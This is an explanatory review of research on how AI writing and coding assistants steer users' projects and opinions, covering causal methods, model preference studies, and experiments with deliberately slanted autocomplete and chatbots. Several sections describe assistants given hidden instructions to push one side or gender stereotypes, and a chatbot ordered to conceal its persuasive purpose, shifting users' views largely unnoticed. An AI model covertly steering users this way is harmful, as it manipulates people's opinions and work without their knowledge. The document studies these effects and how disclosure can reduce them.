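# Measuring how AI assistants steer the direction of shared projects

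## What it means for an assistant to steer a project

AI assistants now help people write essays, program software and design products. They are built on large language models, which are programs that learn from very large collections of text to produce new text. A person describes a task, the assistant supplies text, code or suggestions, and they go back and forth until the work is finished. Many researchers have studied whether this help makes the work faster or better. More recently, some have also studied whether it changes what people make, such as the thesis of an essay, the tools a program depends on, or how large a project becomes.

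Suppose a volunteer at a rowing club asks a coding assistant for a web page where members can reserve boats. The assistant proposes keeping the reservations in a database, and she agrees. It then proposes that members log in, so that nobody can cancel someone else's booking, and she agrees again. Logins require password resets, which require an outside email service, and she approves both. By evening the club has a working web application with member accounts, a database and a monthly bill. Every proposal was sensible and nobody deceived her, but she had pictured one page and a spreadsheet that the next volunteer could look after without knowing how to program.

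The *direction* of a project is the set of open choices that define it: its thesis, topics, requirements, tools, style and scope. An assistant *steers* a project when it causes that direction to differ from what it would otherwise have been. A *model preference* is an option that a model consistently favours when the task leaves the choice open. The term describes a behavioural tendency and implies no intent. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) use "preference" similarly in *AI Revealed Preferences*, to mean a disposition to choose one thing over another, and so set aside whether models are conscious or feel pleasure.

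"Steering" is a neutral term here. An assistant that talks a user out of storing passwords as plain text has steered the project, and most users would welcome that.

### Four claims that need different evidence

Someone who complains that an assistant steered a project may mean any of four things:

1. The assistant contributed. Some of the choices in the finished work came from it.
2. The project changed because of the assistant. Without it, the work would have gone in another direction.
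3. The change points toward something the model favours.
4. The user would reject the change on reflection.

It isn't safe to infer one of these from another. The assistant clearly contributed the idea of logins to the rowing club's page, but the volunteer might have added them herself a week later, after the first mistaken cancellation, in which case the contribution changed little. An assistant may also ask how many members the club has and so prompt the volunteer to add a waiting list that she would not otherwise have added. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) calls this indirect influence, meaning that one party's action leads the other to introduce a choice. The paper also describes a student who types every word of an essay after a model has proposed its central thesis, so that the finished text would look entirely human.

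An assistant can change a project's direction without showing a preference of its own. For example, it might move one club toward a database and the next toward a spreadsheet, depending on how each volunteer words the request. A change toward something the assistant favours may still suit the user well.

The claim about rejection depends on *endorsement*, a user's acceptance of a change after learning of it and of the alternatives. Approval along the way is weak evidence of endorsement. The volunteer saw one proposal at a time and never saw the spreadsheet version beside the application. In agentic settings, where the model uses tools and takes many steps between messages from the user, she might not have seen every proposal. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026) contrasts agentic tools with autocomplete. A developer who accepts a suggested line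 can see which outside package it brings in, whereas an agentic tool adds packages as part of a larger plan, without the developer approving each one. A user who approves the plan therefore also approves choices they may never have noticed.

Users who don't know a choice was made haven't rejected it either. Kim and colleagues showed ten people an analysis of their own travel-planning sessions with a model. One participant said they agreed with the final outputs but "didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". That remark is good evidence that the model contributed to the plan, but it doesn't establish whether the participant endorsed the model's choices, since people can agree with a result without having compared it with alternatives. Which tests a change should pass to count as acceptable is a separate question.

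### The comparison nobody can observe

The causal claim is the hardest to support for any single project. If Y(1) is the direction the project takes with the assistant and Y(0) is the direction it takes without, steering is the difference between the two, but only one of them ever happens. The statistician Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference in 1986, as *From controlled to undisciplined data* (2020) recounts. The volunteer can't find out what she would have built without the assistant by rebuilding the page on her own next week, because she will already know about logins.

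Y(0) also needs a definition. "Without the assistant" could mean working alone, working with a search engine, asking a friend who programs, or using a different assistant, and each gives a different answer. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) makes it a formal condition that both states be well defined before the difference between them means anything. One unit's outcome must also not depend on whether another unit received the treatment. This condition may not fully hold for AI assistants, because a programmer who works alone still reads tutorials and copies code that other people wrote with AI help. Work produced "without AI" may therefore drift in the same direction as work produced with it, and comparing the two would then understate the effect.

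Comparing people who happen to use an assistant with people who do not may not isolate the assistant's effect, because the two groups may also differ in skill, time pressure or the kind of work they do. *Causal Inference for Human-Language Model Collaboration* (2024) gives an example of the same problem from 1,445 writing sessions with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Whether a piece is argumentative or creative can affect both how people revise the model's text and how formal the result is, so revision and formality could be correlated even if neither caused the other.

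Researchers therefore rely on substitutes for the missing comparison:

- Random assignment lets chance decide who gets the assistant, so that the difference between the group averages estimates the average effect.
- Revising the same draft twice, once with a model and once without, holds the starting point fixed.
- A control model, meaning a second model with the same task, helps separate one model's tendency from what any model would do.
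- Interaction logs record who introduced which choice, and when.

Random assignment comes closest to answering the causal question because it provides an *unaided baseline*, which is what comparable people produce on the same task without the assistant. However, it gives only the average effect, not the effect on any one person. With logs, researchers can follow a single project closely, but they can't see how it would have gone without the assistant. Kim and colleagues, who use logs, describe their contribution scores as estimates, not as measures of responsibility or of acceptable use.

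### Finding out what a model favours

Suppose an experiment shows that an assistant moves projects toward a certain option. It would be circular to infer from this that the model favours the option, and then to explain the movement by the preference. The preference needs evidence of its own, from outside the collaboration. (Some experimenters avoid the problem by planting a slant themselves, as in the studies of opinionated autocomplete. A planted bias shows what a slanted assistant can do to its users and leaves open which way an ordinary one leans.)

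An investigator can get that evidence either by asking the model what it prefers or by watching what it chooses when nobody has told it what to choose. Economists call the results stated and revealed preferences. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to language models, comparing the principles a model gives in answer to general questions with the decisions it makes in concrete situations.

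Models give very consistent answers when asked about their preferences. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, had five models choose between every pair of 72 entities that could receive donations, and separately had them rank 36 of these from best to worst. The two orderings were nearly the same, with rank correlations of .91 to .92, where 1 would mean identical order. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a single ranking to each of seven models' answers in each of four subject areas. On average, the rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting.

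The models' stated preferences predicted their advice much better than their performance on tasks. When Slama and colleagues asked the same models which of two entities a user should donate to, the advice closely matched the stated preferences (correlations of .94 to .98). They then gave the models reading-comprehension questions and told them that correct answers would earn money for a named entity. Two models did slightly better for entities they preferred, one showed the opposite pattern and two showed no relation. In the model with the strongest positive relation, accuracy for the most and least preferred entities differed by less than one percentage point. On longer tasks with tools, the team found no effect, but the test was too small to detect a weak one.

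The advice result matters more for steering, since advice is one of the main ways an assistant could influence a project's direction. But it is a little less impressive than it looks, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I give to?" are similar questions. The second prompt also acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which, as Slama and colleagues point out, may have given the models permission to use their own preferences.

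Models' stated preferences match their behavior less closely when the task is less like the question they were asked. Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, asked eight models, all now old, to list the best technologies for a software project, and in separate sessions asked them to write the first code for it. The recommendations only weakly predicted what the models used. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, compared the opinions that models express when asked with the slant they add when they edit other people's posts, and found only a moderate correlation (r = .41). For example, the models spoke well of atheism when asked, but tended to slant posts against it when editing.

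Part of the trouble is how investigators put the question. A model that must pick A or B will pick one even if it has no leaning, so a forced choice can create the appearance of a preference. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models also answer that two values were equal or that it depended. When the question was abstract, the models gave one of those answers in 48% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the model. With these undecided answers excluded, stated preferences matched forced choices in concrete dilemmas much better; for one large Llama model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. But when the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because too few decisive choices remained to rank.

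For work on shared projects, watching what a model does seems the better guide, provided the choice is really open and has consequences. Wang and colleagues required 20 models to start on whichever task they picked. They also shuffled the order of the options, which proved necessary because several models strongly favored options because of their position. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* applies a similar idea to software. The firm gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, requests such as "add caching" in four starter projects, named no tool in any prompt, and reset the project after each request. The model Claude Fable 5 chose PostgreSQL in 24 of 45 answers about databases. It mentioned MongoDB, a rival database, in a third of the answers but never chose it.

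Amplifying sells benchmarks of this kind to tool makers, so it has a stake in the idea that models' choices matter, but its study design is still sound. Its results suggest that models' preferences depend on context, since the winning tool changed with the type of project in 13 of 20 categories. A consistent choice isn't necessarily a bad one either, as PostgreSQL may simply suit those projects.

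### A worked example with a database

An example with invented figures helps distinguish the four claims. Many teams start comparable software projects, and each is randomly assigned to work without an assistant, with assistant A, or with assistant B. The outcome is the share of teams in each group that choose a particular database.

| Condition | Share choosing the database |
|---|---|
| No assistant | 30% |
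| Assistant B | 40% |
| Assistant A | 55% |

A's total effect is 55 − 30 = 25 percentage points, and its excess over B is 55 − 40 = 15 points. The total effect is relevant to a team choosing between A and working alone, and the excess over B to a team choosing between A and B.

Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, use the A-minus-B form to test whether coding models favor their makers' own services. They subtract a control model's rate because popularity or good documentation might lead any model to the same service, and subtracting helps remove that effect. But it also cancels every preference that A and B share, and models share many. Wang and colleagues found a median correlation of about 0.79 between pairs of models in the types of question they preferred to answer. The 10 points that B adds to the unaided baseline are also steering, even though they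 aren't specific to A.

The 25-point difference is also a net figure. If A led no teams away from this database, then exactly 25 of every 100 teams switched to it because of A. If A did lead some teams away, the number that switched to it could be as high as 55. In that extreme case, all 30 teams that would have chosen the database without A chose something else.

Even under this assumption, we can't tell which teams chose the database because of assistant A. Of every 100 teams with A, 55 end up with the database, and 30 of those would have chosen it anyway. A made the difference for the other 25, so the chance that it did for a team drawn at random from the 55 is 25/55, or about 45%. A log might not help identify the 25, because A might have proposed the database to all 55 teams.

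Suppose that 10 of the 25 teams would reverse the choice if someone showed them the alternatives. The unendorsed shift is then 10 points, and the other 15 points are a change that the teams accept. Those 15 points match A's excess over B only by coincidence, since the ten teams that would reverse might include some that B would also have moved. Counting all 25 points as harm overstates the case, but the fact that every team clicked "approve" doesn't show that there was no harm, because ten of them would reverse the choice after seeing the alternatives.

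None of these figures shows that A favours the database. Testing that would require giving A the same projects many times, with no team present and the choice left open, and counting how often it picks the database. If A picks it in most runs, and more often than B does, the 15-point excess is consistent with a preference. If A seldom picks it when working alone, the excess has another cause. For example, A's questions may lead teams to describe needs that this database happens to meet.

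## Writing with an autocomplete that takes sides

Maurice Jakesch, Mor Naaman and several colleagues have built biases into autocomplete assistants, which suggest how a sentence might continue and let the writer accept the suggestion or keep typing. The first two of three related studies measured how much a biased autocomplete shifts people's essays and opinions, and the third investigated why.

### Is social media good for society?

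In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) paid 1,506 people in the United States to write a post of at least five sentences, on a mock-up of Reddit, about whether social media is good for society. They randomly assigned 507 people to write alone, 508 to write with an assistant whose suggestions favored the view that it is good, and 491 to write with one whose suggestions favored the view that it is bad. When a writer in either assisted group paused for three-quarters of a second, the software requested a continuation from GPT-3 and displayed it letter by letter. The writer could accept it one word at a time with the tab key.

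The team needed two hidden instructions to keep GPT-3 arguing for one side. The first came before the writer's text and told the model to explain why social media is good, or bad. It failed when a writer argued firmly for the other side, because the model then continued in the writer's direction. The team therefore inserted a second instruction just before the writer's latest sentence, telling the model to add one more sentence on the assigned side. With both in place, human labellers judged that 86% of a sample of the assistant's complete sentences supported the intended view. When the writer had already begun the sentence, 62% of the suggestions did.

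The labellers also read what the participants wrote. People who worked alone argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences and bad in 38%. Participants were 2.04 times as likely to argue that it is good when they used the favourable assistant, and 2.0 times as likely to argue that it is bad when they used the critical one. These ratios come from a logistic regression, which normally yields ratios of odds, so "twice as likely" probably overstates the change. Multiplying the odds by those amounts would raise the 28% to about 44% and the 38% to about 55%.

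Some of this effect came from convenience. Participants earned $1.50 for about six minutes' work, and the effect was largest among those who finished in under 160 seconds. On a scale from −1 (social media is bad) to 1 (it is good), their posts differed from the control group's by 0.38 on average, compared with 0.20 for those who took four to six minutes. But 0.20 is still a real difference, and few participants let the assistant write the whole post. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words, and about a quarter of participants accepted no suggestions.

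The participants then took a survey about social media. In the control group, 35% said it is good for society, compared with 45% of those whose assistant had argued that it is. The favourable assistant moved average opinion by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19, both small effects by the usual conventions. The team did not ask for people's opinions beforehand because stating a view might have committed them to it. Instead, it asked at the end what they had believed before the task, and found that the assistants had affected those answers too, by 0.14 standard deviations. Asking users afterwards what they originally wanted may therefore be an unreliable way to measure steering, because the assistant may also have changed how they remember it.

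Participants were assigned to groups at random, so the differences between the groups are good evidence that the slanted assistants caused the change. Comparing an assistant with no assistant mixes the effect of the slant with the effect of having autocomplete. But the favourable and critical assistants ran on the same model, differed only in their hidden instructions, and pushed people in opposite directions, which is hard to explain by anything other than the slant.

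### Five more topics and a list of arguments

Jakesch and colleagues had picked a topic on which few people hold entrenched views. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch, Naaman and three others studied more contentious topics in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. The paper reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 participants. According to Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, the 1,485 participants in the first experiment wrote about standardized testing in education. Some wrote alone. Others had an autocomplete, running on GPT-3.5, that favoured testing and offered about 24 words at a time. A third group had no autocomplete but read a list of the model's arguments before writing. Everyone then answered a survey that hid the question about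 testing among unrelated ones.

Opinions in the autocomplete group ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's side than those in the control group. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* explains that the scale ran from 1 for "no" to 5 for "yes", with 3 for "not sure". The difference is an average, so it doesn't show whether many people moved a little or a few moved a lot.

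In the second experiment, which had 1,097 participants, the researchers also recorded people's opinions weeks before the writing task so they could measure how far each person moved. They then randomly assigned each participant one of four topics: the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms, or fracking. The assistant, now running on GPT-4, made liberal suggestions on some topics and conservative ones on others. When one participant began with "In my view", for example, it suggested that the death penalty "should be illegal in America because it violates the Eighth Amendment". The opinions of people who wrote with the assistant moved toward its side, while those of the control group did not move.

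The first experiment included a list of arguments to check whether participants had simply learned some good arguments for testing and found them convincing. If so, reading the list should have worked as well as seeing the arguments in the text box. The autocomplete had a stronger effect, so information alone probably doesn't explain the whole shift. But the list appeared only once, before the writing, and participants could skim it, while the autocomplete suggested new arguments as they typed, fitted to the sentence in progress. Repetition and better timing might account for much of the difference without any special effect of writing together.

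About 30% of the autocomplete group accepted no suggested words, and their opinions shifted as well. This result is harder to interpret than the main one. Participants were randomly assigned the assistant but chose whether to use its suggestions, so those who refused every suggestion may have differed from the control group from the start. In the social media experiment, people accepted fewer suggestions when they disagreed with the assistant. If the same was true here, the refusers began further from the assistant's position than the average participant, and comparing them with the control group would understate how far they moved. Some refusers may also have already agreed so strongly that they preferred their own words, which would make the comparison overstate the shift. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* reports the shift among people who used no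 suggested text across all the topics. That is reassuring because the second experiment recorded opinions in advance, which makes initial differences much less of a problem.

Both experiments measured opinions soon after the writing. Someone who has just defended a position in an essay may well give a consistent answer a few minutes later, then return to their earlier view within days. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments also could not identify the mechanism, and listed three candidates. People may adjust their stated opinion to fit what they have written, because the mismatch is uncomfortable. They may infer their opinion from what they see themselves writing. Or the assistant's arguments may be the ones that come to mind most easily when they answer the survey. The third explanation best fits the people who accepted no suggestions, although they could still have put a suggested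 idea into their own words.

### Reading instead of planning

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism by interviewing writers. Nineteen people wrote about social media with a favourable or a critical assistant based on GPT-3. Right afterwards, each watched a replay of the session with an interviewer, who paused it at key moments, such as when a suggestion appeared, and asked what the writer had been thinking and planning at that point.

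Their answers suggested a sequence that the paper calls *reactive writing*, in which people write mainly by responding to suggestions instead of starting from their own ideas. It begins with *attention capture*. The suggestion appeared after the writer stopped typing for a second or two, when they were likely to be planning the next sentence, and most people couldn't help reading it. One participant, a trained writer, complained, "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." This person started typing fast enough to keep the suggestions from appearing.

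The second stage is *agreement-governed inclusion*. The writer reads the suggestion and asks whether it is acceptable, which takes less effort than working out what to say. Participants often applied a low standard. One had meant to write mostly about the benefits of social media but kept accepting critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong", and ended up writing about fake news, mental health and harassment. That was a reasonable way to judge each sentence, but the participant never compared the critical essay with the favourable one they had planned. Others accepted text because it was well phrased, and two said they eventually pressed the tab key without reading to the end.

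The last is *post-hoc personalisation*, in which writers adapt the text they accepted to their own voice and experience. One writer doubted that the benefits of social media outweighed the harms, so they deleted "overall" from the suggestion "overall, social media is good for society" and then added a personal example. The edited claim was more cautious, but its framing still came from the assistant. Suggestions could also influence writers who rejected them. Two participants disagreed with their assistant and were moved to argue against it, so its suggestions partly determined their topic.

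Almost all participants felt in control throughout because they could change or delete anything. One said the suggestions had not influenced them, because they had rejected some of them. Another noticed that their essay had drifted from a neutral starting position and was content with that, which is closer to endorsement than most of the interview responses.

Nineteen interviews can suggest a mechanism, but they can't establish how common it is. People explaining a replay of their own behaviour may give neat reasons for things they did without much thought. The team also interviewed nobody who had written alone. Writers lose their thread and abandon plans when they work alone too, and a comparison group would show how often.

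### From suggested topics to written topics

Bhat and colleagues looked for the same pattern on a larger scale in keystroke logs from 1,291 writing sessions. These came from the 1,506 sessions of the original social media experiment, so the analysis re-examines the same people and is not a replication. The team dropped sessions with faulty records or unusual timing, which by the two papers' counts removed about 9% of the control group but about 17% of each group with an assistant. The remaining groups are therefore no longer quite the ones produced by random assignment, which is a particular concern for comparisons of time.

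People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, in roughly 250 seconds compared with 269 for people writing alone. Suggestions were on their screens for about 110 seconds. To account for ordinary pausing, the team calculated how long suggestions would have been on screen for the control group, which came to 72 seconds. The team conservatively estimates that people spent the remaining 40 seconds or so weighing suggestions. Longer essays in the assisted groups could also partly explain why they saved so little time. The degrees of freedom in the time regression imply more than 1,500 sessions, so it may not have used the filtered sample.

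To analyze topics, the team first made a list of them. It took 30% of the text, including both what participants wrote and what the autocomplete suggested, split it into sentences, and had the model GPT-3.5 Turbo propose up to three topics for each. This produced several thousand topics with short descriptions. A program sorted these into 40 clusters by similarity of description, and two researchers merged and split the clusters by hand until they agreed on 20 topics. "Anxiety" and "depression", for instance, became "mental health". A second model, GPT-4o, cut the writing into segments and gave each segment one of the 20 topics or none. A sentence saying that social media can make teenagers lonely and expose them to bullying would yield two topics, while "social media is good for society" would yield none.

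The researchers checked samples of the labels by hand while refining their instructions to GPT-4o, but they do not report how often its labels matched a human labeller's. The starting unit was a burst of typing between two pauses for people with an assistant, but a sentence from the finished essay for the control group. This difference might affect how many topics GPT-4o found in each group.

The main regression tests whether topics that the assistant suggested more often also took up more of the essays, using 40 data points, one for each topic under each assistant. Each additional percentage point in a topic's share of the suggestions was associated with an additional 0.64 points in its share of the finished text. The share of suggestions accounted for 85% of the variation in the share of text (R² = 0.85). For example, "Addiction and distraction" made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's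 suggestions and 14.5% of the text in that group's essays.

Part of this relationship is automatic, because accepting a sentence about addiction adds that topic to the essay. The team therefore repeated the analysis using only the words that participants had typed themselves. The relationship was weaker but still present, with a slope of 0.24 and an R² of 0.51. For individual participants, each suggestion on a topic was associated with 4.43 more words on it in the finished essay, of which the participant had typed 1.95. Participants who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had 3.97 times the odds of covering it in their essay, and 1.65 times the odds of covering it in text they had typed themselves.

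These numbers don't show that the suggestions caused people to write about the suggested topics. Suppose a woman plans to write about her nephew, whom classmates bullied online. She types a sentence about the bullying and pauses. The autocomplete continues whatever text it receives, so it suggests another sentence about bullying. She ignores it and writes two more of her own. In the log, a suggestion about bullying appears alongside self-written text about bullying, although the suggestion had no effect. Her first sentence also counts as self-written text on a suggested topic, although she typed it before the suggestion appeared.

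Some topics are also simply popular. Many people writing about social media will mention keeping in touch with friends, and a model trained on what people write will suggest it often, so suggestions and mentions would rise and fall together even if nobody read the suggestions. The regressions by person also treat nearly 17,000 participant-topic pairs as separate observations, although each participant contributes about twenty and the formulas contain no term for the participant. Their confidence intervals are therefore probably too narrow. In the self-written results, however, a writer who meant to discuss bullying and accepted a sentence about it had less reason to type one, which would make the assistant's influence look smaller than it was.

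Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their work is "not strictly causal". But their data allow a stronger comparison because, apart from the dropped sessions, writers were randomly assigned the favourable or the critical assistant. The favourable group devoted more of its text to global connections and to friends and family, and the critical group devoted more to addiction, bullying and loneliness. What each writer typed first can't explain a difference between the groups as a whole. So the assistants did change the topics people wrote about, but it is uncertain how much of the effect passed through people's own sentences. Researchers could test this by randomly withholding the suggestion after some pauses or randomly choosing each suggestion's topic.

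### A different team and a different bias

All three studies come from overlapping groups of authors, so independent evidence is valuable. *Contaminated Collaboration* (Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues, 2026), a study from Brac University in Dhaka, provides some. The researchers asked 123 students to write a career plan for a fictional graduate, using biographies that were identical except for the name and pronouns. Some students wrote alone, and others used a chat assistant built on Llama 3.3. For one group, the assistant had hidden instructions to steer men toward typically male occupations and women toward typically female ones. For another, its hidden instructions were to judge only by the person's experience and skills.

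An automatic classifier labelled each sentence as agentic (describing independence or achievement) or communal (describing warmth and cooperation). The team measured the gap as the average share of agentic sentences in essays about men minus the average share in essays about women. They also counted how often the recommended occupation matched the stereotype for the graduate's gender.

| Condition | Agentic gap | Stereotyped occupation |
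|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.117 | 45% |
| Neutral assistant | 0.032 | 39% |
| Biased assistant | 0.242 | 71% |

The biased assistant changed the essays about women but had little effect on those about men. Essays written with the neutral assistant did slightly better on both measures than those written without one, but the difference in stereotyped occupations could easily be due to chance (p = .66). Hossain and colleagues write that students can "unknowingly internalize gender stereotypes" this way. Their data don't show this, because they measured the essays and not the students' beliefs, and a student in a hurry could have copied the recommended occupation from the chat. Like the autocomplete experiments, the study is still evidence that a planted bias can get into people's work, even though it involved a different interface, country and kind of bias.

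Wambsganss and colleagues (2023) found no gender bias in peer reviews that students wrote in German with an AI assistant. But the assistant's suggestions showed no measurable bias either, so the result is little evidence of what a biased assistant would do. Baumler and Daumé (2026) found that stereotyped word suggestions made people's stories more stereotyped, while suggestions against the stereotype failed to cancel people's tendency toward stereotypes. Suggestions may work better when they push people in a direction they already lean. If so, we can't reliably predict the effect of one slant from the effect of its opposite.

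### Noticing the slant and warning people about it

Few participants in any of these studies noticed a bias. In the social media experiment, only 10% of writers judged the assistant's suggestions unbalanced when they favored the writer's own view. When the suggestions favored the opposing view, 30% did, and more than half still called the assistant balanced and reasonable. Science News reports that in the later experiments, about three-quarters of those with AI support agreed that the suggestions were "reasonable and balanced". None of the 42 students who used the stereotyping assistant noticed anything unusual.

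The wording of the question may exaggerate this blindness a little. A suggestion can be perfectly reasonable and still argue one side, and a participant who thinks so has no good way to answer. Nor is everyone who denies having been influenced mistaken. With the favourable assistant, the share who called social media good for society rose from 35% to 45%, which requires only about one person in ten to have changed their answer. A large majority could truthfully say that it had not changed theirs. The effect on the essays was bigger, however, and only 34% of the writers who shared the assistant's view, and about 20% of those who did not, thought it had inspired or changed their argument. (Users' errors about who contributed a particular idea are a separate matter, which logs can help to settle.)

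In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested whether telling people about the slant would reduce its influence. They warned some participants before the task and debriefed others straight after it, but neither reduced the shift. Dolan describes the warning as a notice that the tool was biased, while Science News compares it to the standard disclaimer that ChatGPT can make mistakes. The difference could matter, since other research suggests that a warning's content affects whether it works.

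General warning labels have not worked well. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on an AI that gives flattering advice about personal relationships. A label that only identified it as an AI had no effect. Labels that described the flattery and its effects lowered people's opinion of the system, but did not reliably make them less susceptible to its advice.

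A much more specific disclosure worked better. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot moved participants' support by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale when it had no label, and by 13.1 points when it had a prominent "AI-generated" label. A third group saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method, and the order to conceal its purpose. Their support moved by only 6.3 points. The plain label gave participants little new information, because at least 98% of every group, including the one without a label, knew they were talking to an AI.

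Two other studies found that knowledge about the system can protect people. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) found that ChatGPT was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased, in three-round conversations where it tried to correct their misconceptions about economics. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026), participants sorted items into categories with help from an AI that made systematic mistakes. Warnings generally reduced their errors. In the last of the three experiments, the warning did not stop people from following bad recommendations while using the AI, but it made them less likely to repeat its mistake when they worked alone.

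Warnings may still work, despite the autocomplete result. In a classification task, a warned participant knows to look for wrong answers, but a one-sided essay may contain no errors, and telling people to be careful doesn't show them which arguments are missing. The instructions that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr displayed told people which side they would hear. Their chatbot also presented its arguments separately, where people could resist them, whereas an autocomplete inserts its argument into the writer's own sentence. Either difference could explain the better result. Showing the hidden instruction beside each suggestion would be a direct test, and Williams-Ceci has also wondered whether warnings need to appear alongside the suggestions to have an effect.

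### What a planted slant says about ordinary assistants

These results are most directly relevant to a company that chose to give its assistant an opinion, as the experimenters did. They are less informative about an assistant that nobody has given an opinion. The social media experiment used a deliberately strong slant, which its designers had trouble producing. With a single instruction at the start, GPT-3 stopped supporting its assigned position once a writer argued firmly against it. Without an assigned position, an autocomplete of that kind might mostly have echoed the writer, which would make it more likely to reinforce an essay's direction than to reverse it. Its own leaning would have had the most influence in the first sentences, or when the writer had no clear view.

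An assistant without a planted slant can still have one. The neutral assistant in the career study treated men and women alike, but the essays it wrote by itself recommended male-dominated occupations to 67.5% of each. Students who used it recommended those occupations to 62% of the men and 60% of the women. The biographies may have pointed toward those jobs, so this is only weak evidence of a slant. The neutral assistant was also instructed to ignore stereotypes, and an ordinary product may not be. Measuring how assistants without a planted slant affect people's opinions takes a different design, such as the one in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), where 1,501 writers edited AI-written versions of their own views.

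Another reason for caution is that GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are all several generations old. A newer model might write more persuasive suggestions, which would strengthen the effect, or it might be better at working out what writers want to say and helping them say it, which would weaken the effect. The experiments don't show which influence would be stronger.

Participants also wrote only one essay, in about five minutes and for a small payment, so they had little reason to defend their original plan. They might read more carefully when working on a report that carries their name, and a colleague might object to a one-sided draft. But they might also use the same assistant every day for years. Small shifts could accumulate over that time, or people could learn to recognise the assistant's habits and discount them. An experiment that followed writers for months, with one group using an unmodified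 assistant, would be far more useful than another five-minute essay experiment with a stronger slant.

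## Comparing human and AI revisions of the same draft

Researchers can have a model revise the same draft a person has revised, then compare the two revisions to see which way the model steers the text when nobody has given it a side to argue. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, did this with 86 essays about self-driving cars. Three models changed the essays more than the writers had, and moved most of them in the same direction.

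### Eighty-six drafts and five instructions

Kashefi, Afrin and colleagues collected the essays for *ArgRewrite V.2* (2022) at two universities in Pittsburgh. Most of the writers were students, and about one in seven were non-students, mainly postdoctoral researchers and lecturers. Everyone read the same article on the pros and cons of self-driving cars, then wrote an opinion piece for or against them. A few days later, each writer received an expert's comments on the draft and revised it at home. First drafts averaged 516 words and second drafts 568. Both drafts existed more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, since *Effective Interfaces for Student-Driven Revision Sessions for Argumentative Writing* (2021) reports on the same 86 people.

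Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They tested each of five instructions with and without the expert's comments.

| Name of the instruction | What it told the model |
|---|---|
| General | "Revise the essay." |
| Minimal | "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count." |
| Grammar | "Revise this essay for grammar." |
| Completion | "The text is only the first paragraph. Finish the rest of the essay." |
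| Expansion | "Expand on the ideas in the following draft with more detail and depth." |

Because both revisions start from the same draft, the writer's skill and original opinion can't explain the difference between them. The fairest comparison uses AI revisions made with the general instruction and the expert's comments, because that task is close to the one the writers had. Completion and expansion require new material, so large changes are expected there.

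No person reviewed the AI revision to restore a favourite sentence or object to a new conclusion. The design therefore compares two revisers, and the AI revision shows how the model would change a draft if the writer accepted every edit.

### Size and direction

An *embedding* represents a text as a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space, with similar texts close together. A revision is then an arrow from the first draft to the second. The arrow's length gives the size of the change, and its angle gives the direction.

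Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show why direction matters. Suppose four revisions move their essays by (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Each change has length 1, but the average change is (0, 0), so the essays have not shifted as a group. Now suppose four revisions each move their essay by (0.5, 0). Each change is half as large, but the average is also (0.5, 0). If each writer fixed the problems in their own essay, we would expect the changes to point in different directions. Changes that all point the same way suggest a *directional bias*, an average shift in one direction across many texts.

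Abdulhai and colleagues found that human revisions shifted the essays' embeddings slightly and in different directions, while the models' revisions shifted them further and mostly in the same direction. Among the models, GPT-5 mini moved the essays furthest and Claude moved them least. The pattern appeared with two different embedding models. The expert's comments can't fully explain why the models' revisions moved in a similar direction, since the human writers had the same comments and their revisions did not.

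The paper calls this *homogenisation*, which means a loss of variety across people's work. Parallel arrows alone don't establish that, because two essays that start 10 units apart and both move 3 units in the same direction are still 10 units apart. Showing homogenisation would require measuring the distances between essays and finding that the revised versions are closer to each other than the drafts were.

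The size of the shift also depends heavily on the instruction. In the team's plots for the embedding model MiniLM with no expert comments, the minimal instruction produced shifts of 0.240 for GPT-5 mini and 0.347 for Gemini, while the grammar instruction produced 0.051 and 0.039. The word "minimal" is misleading because that prompt told the models to rewrite the essay and limited only its length, so a model that changed most of the sentences was still following the prompt.

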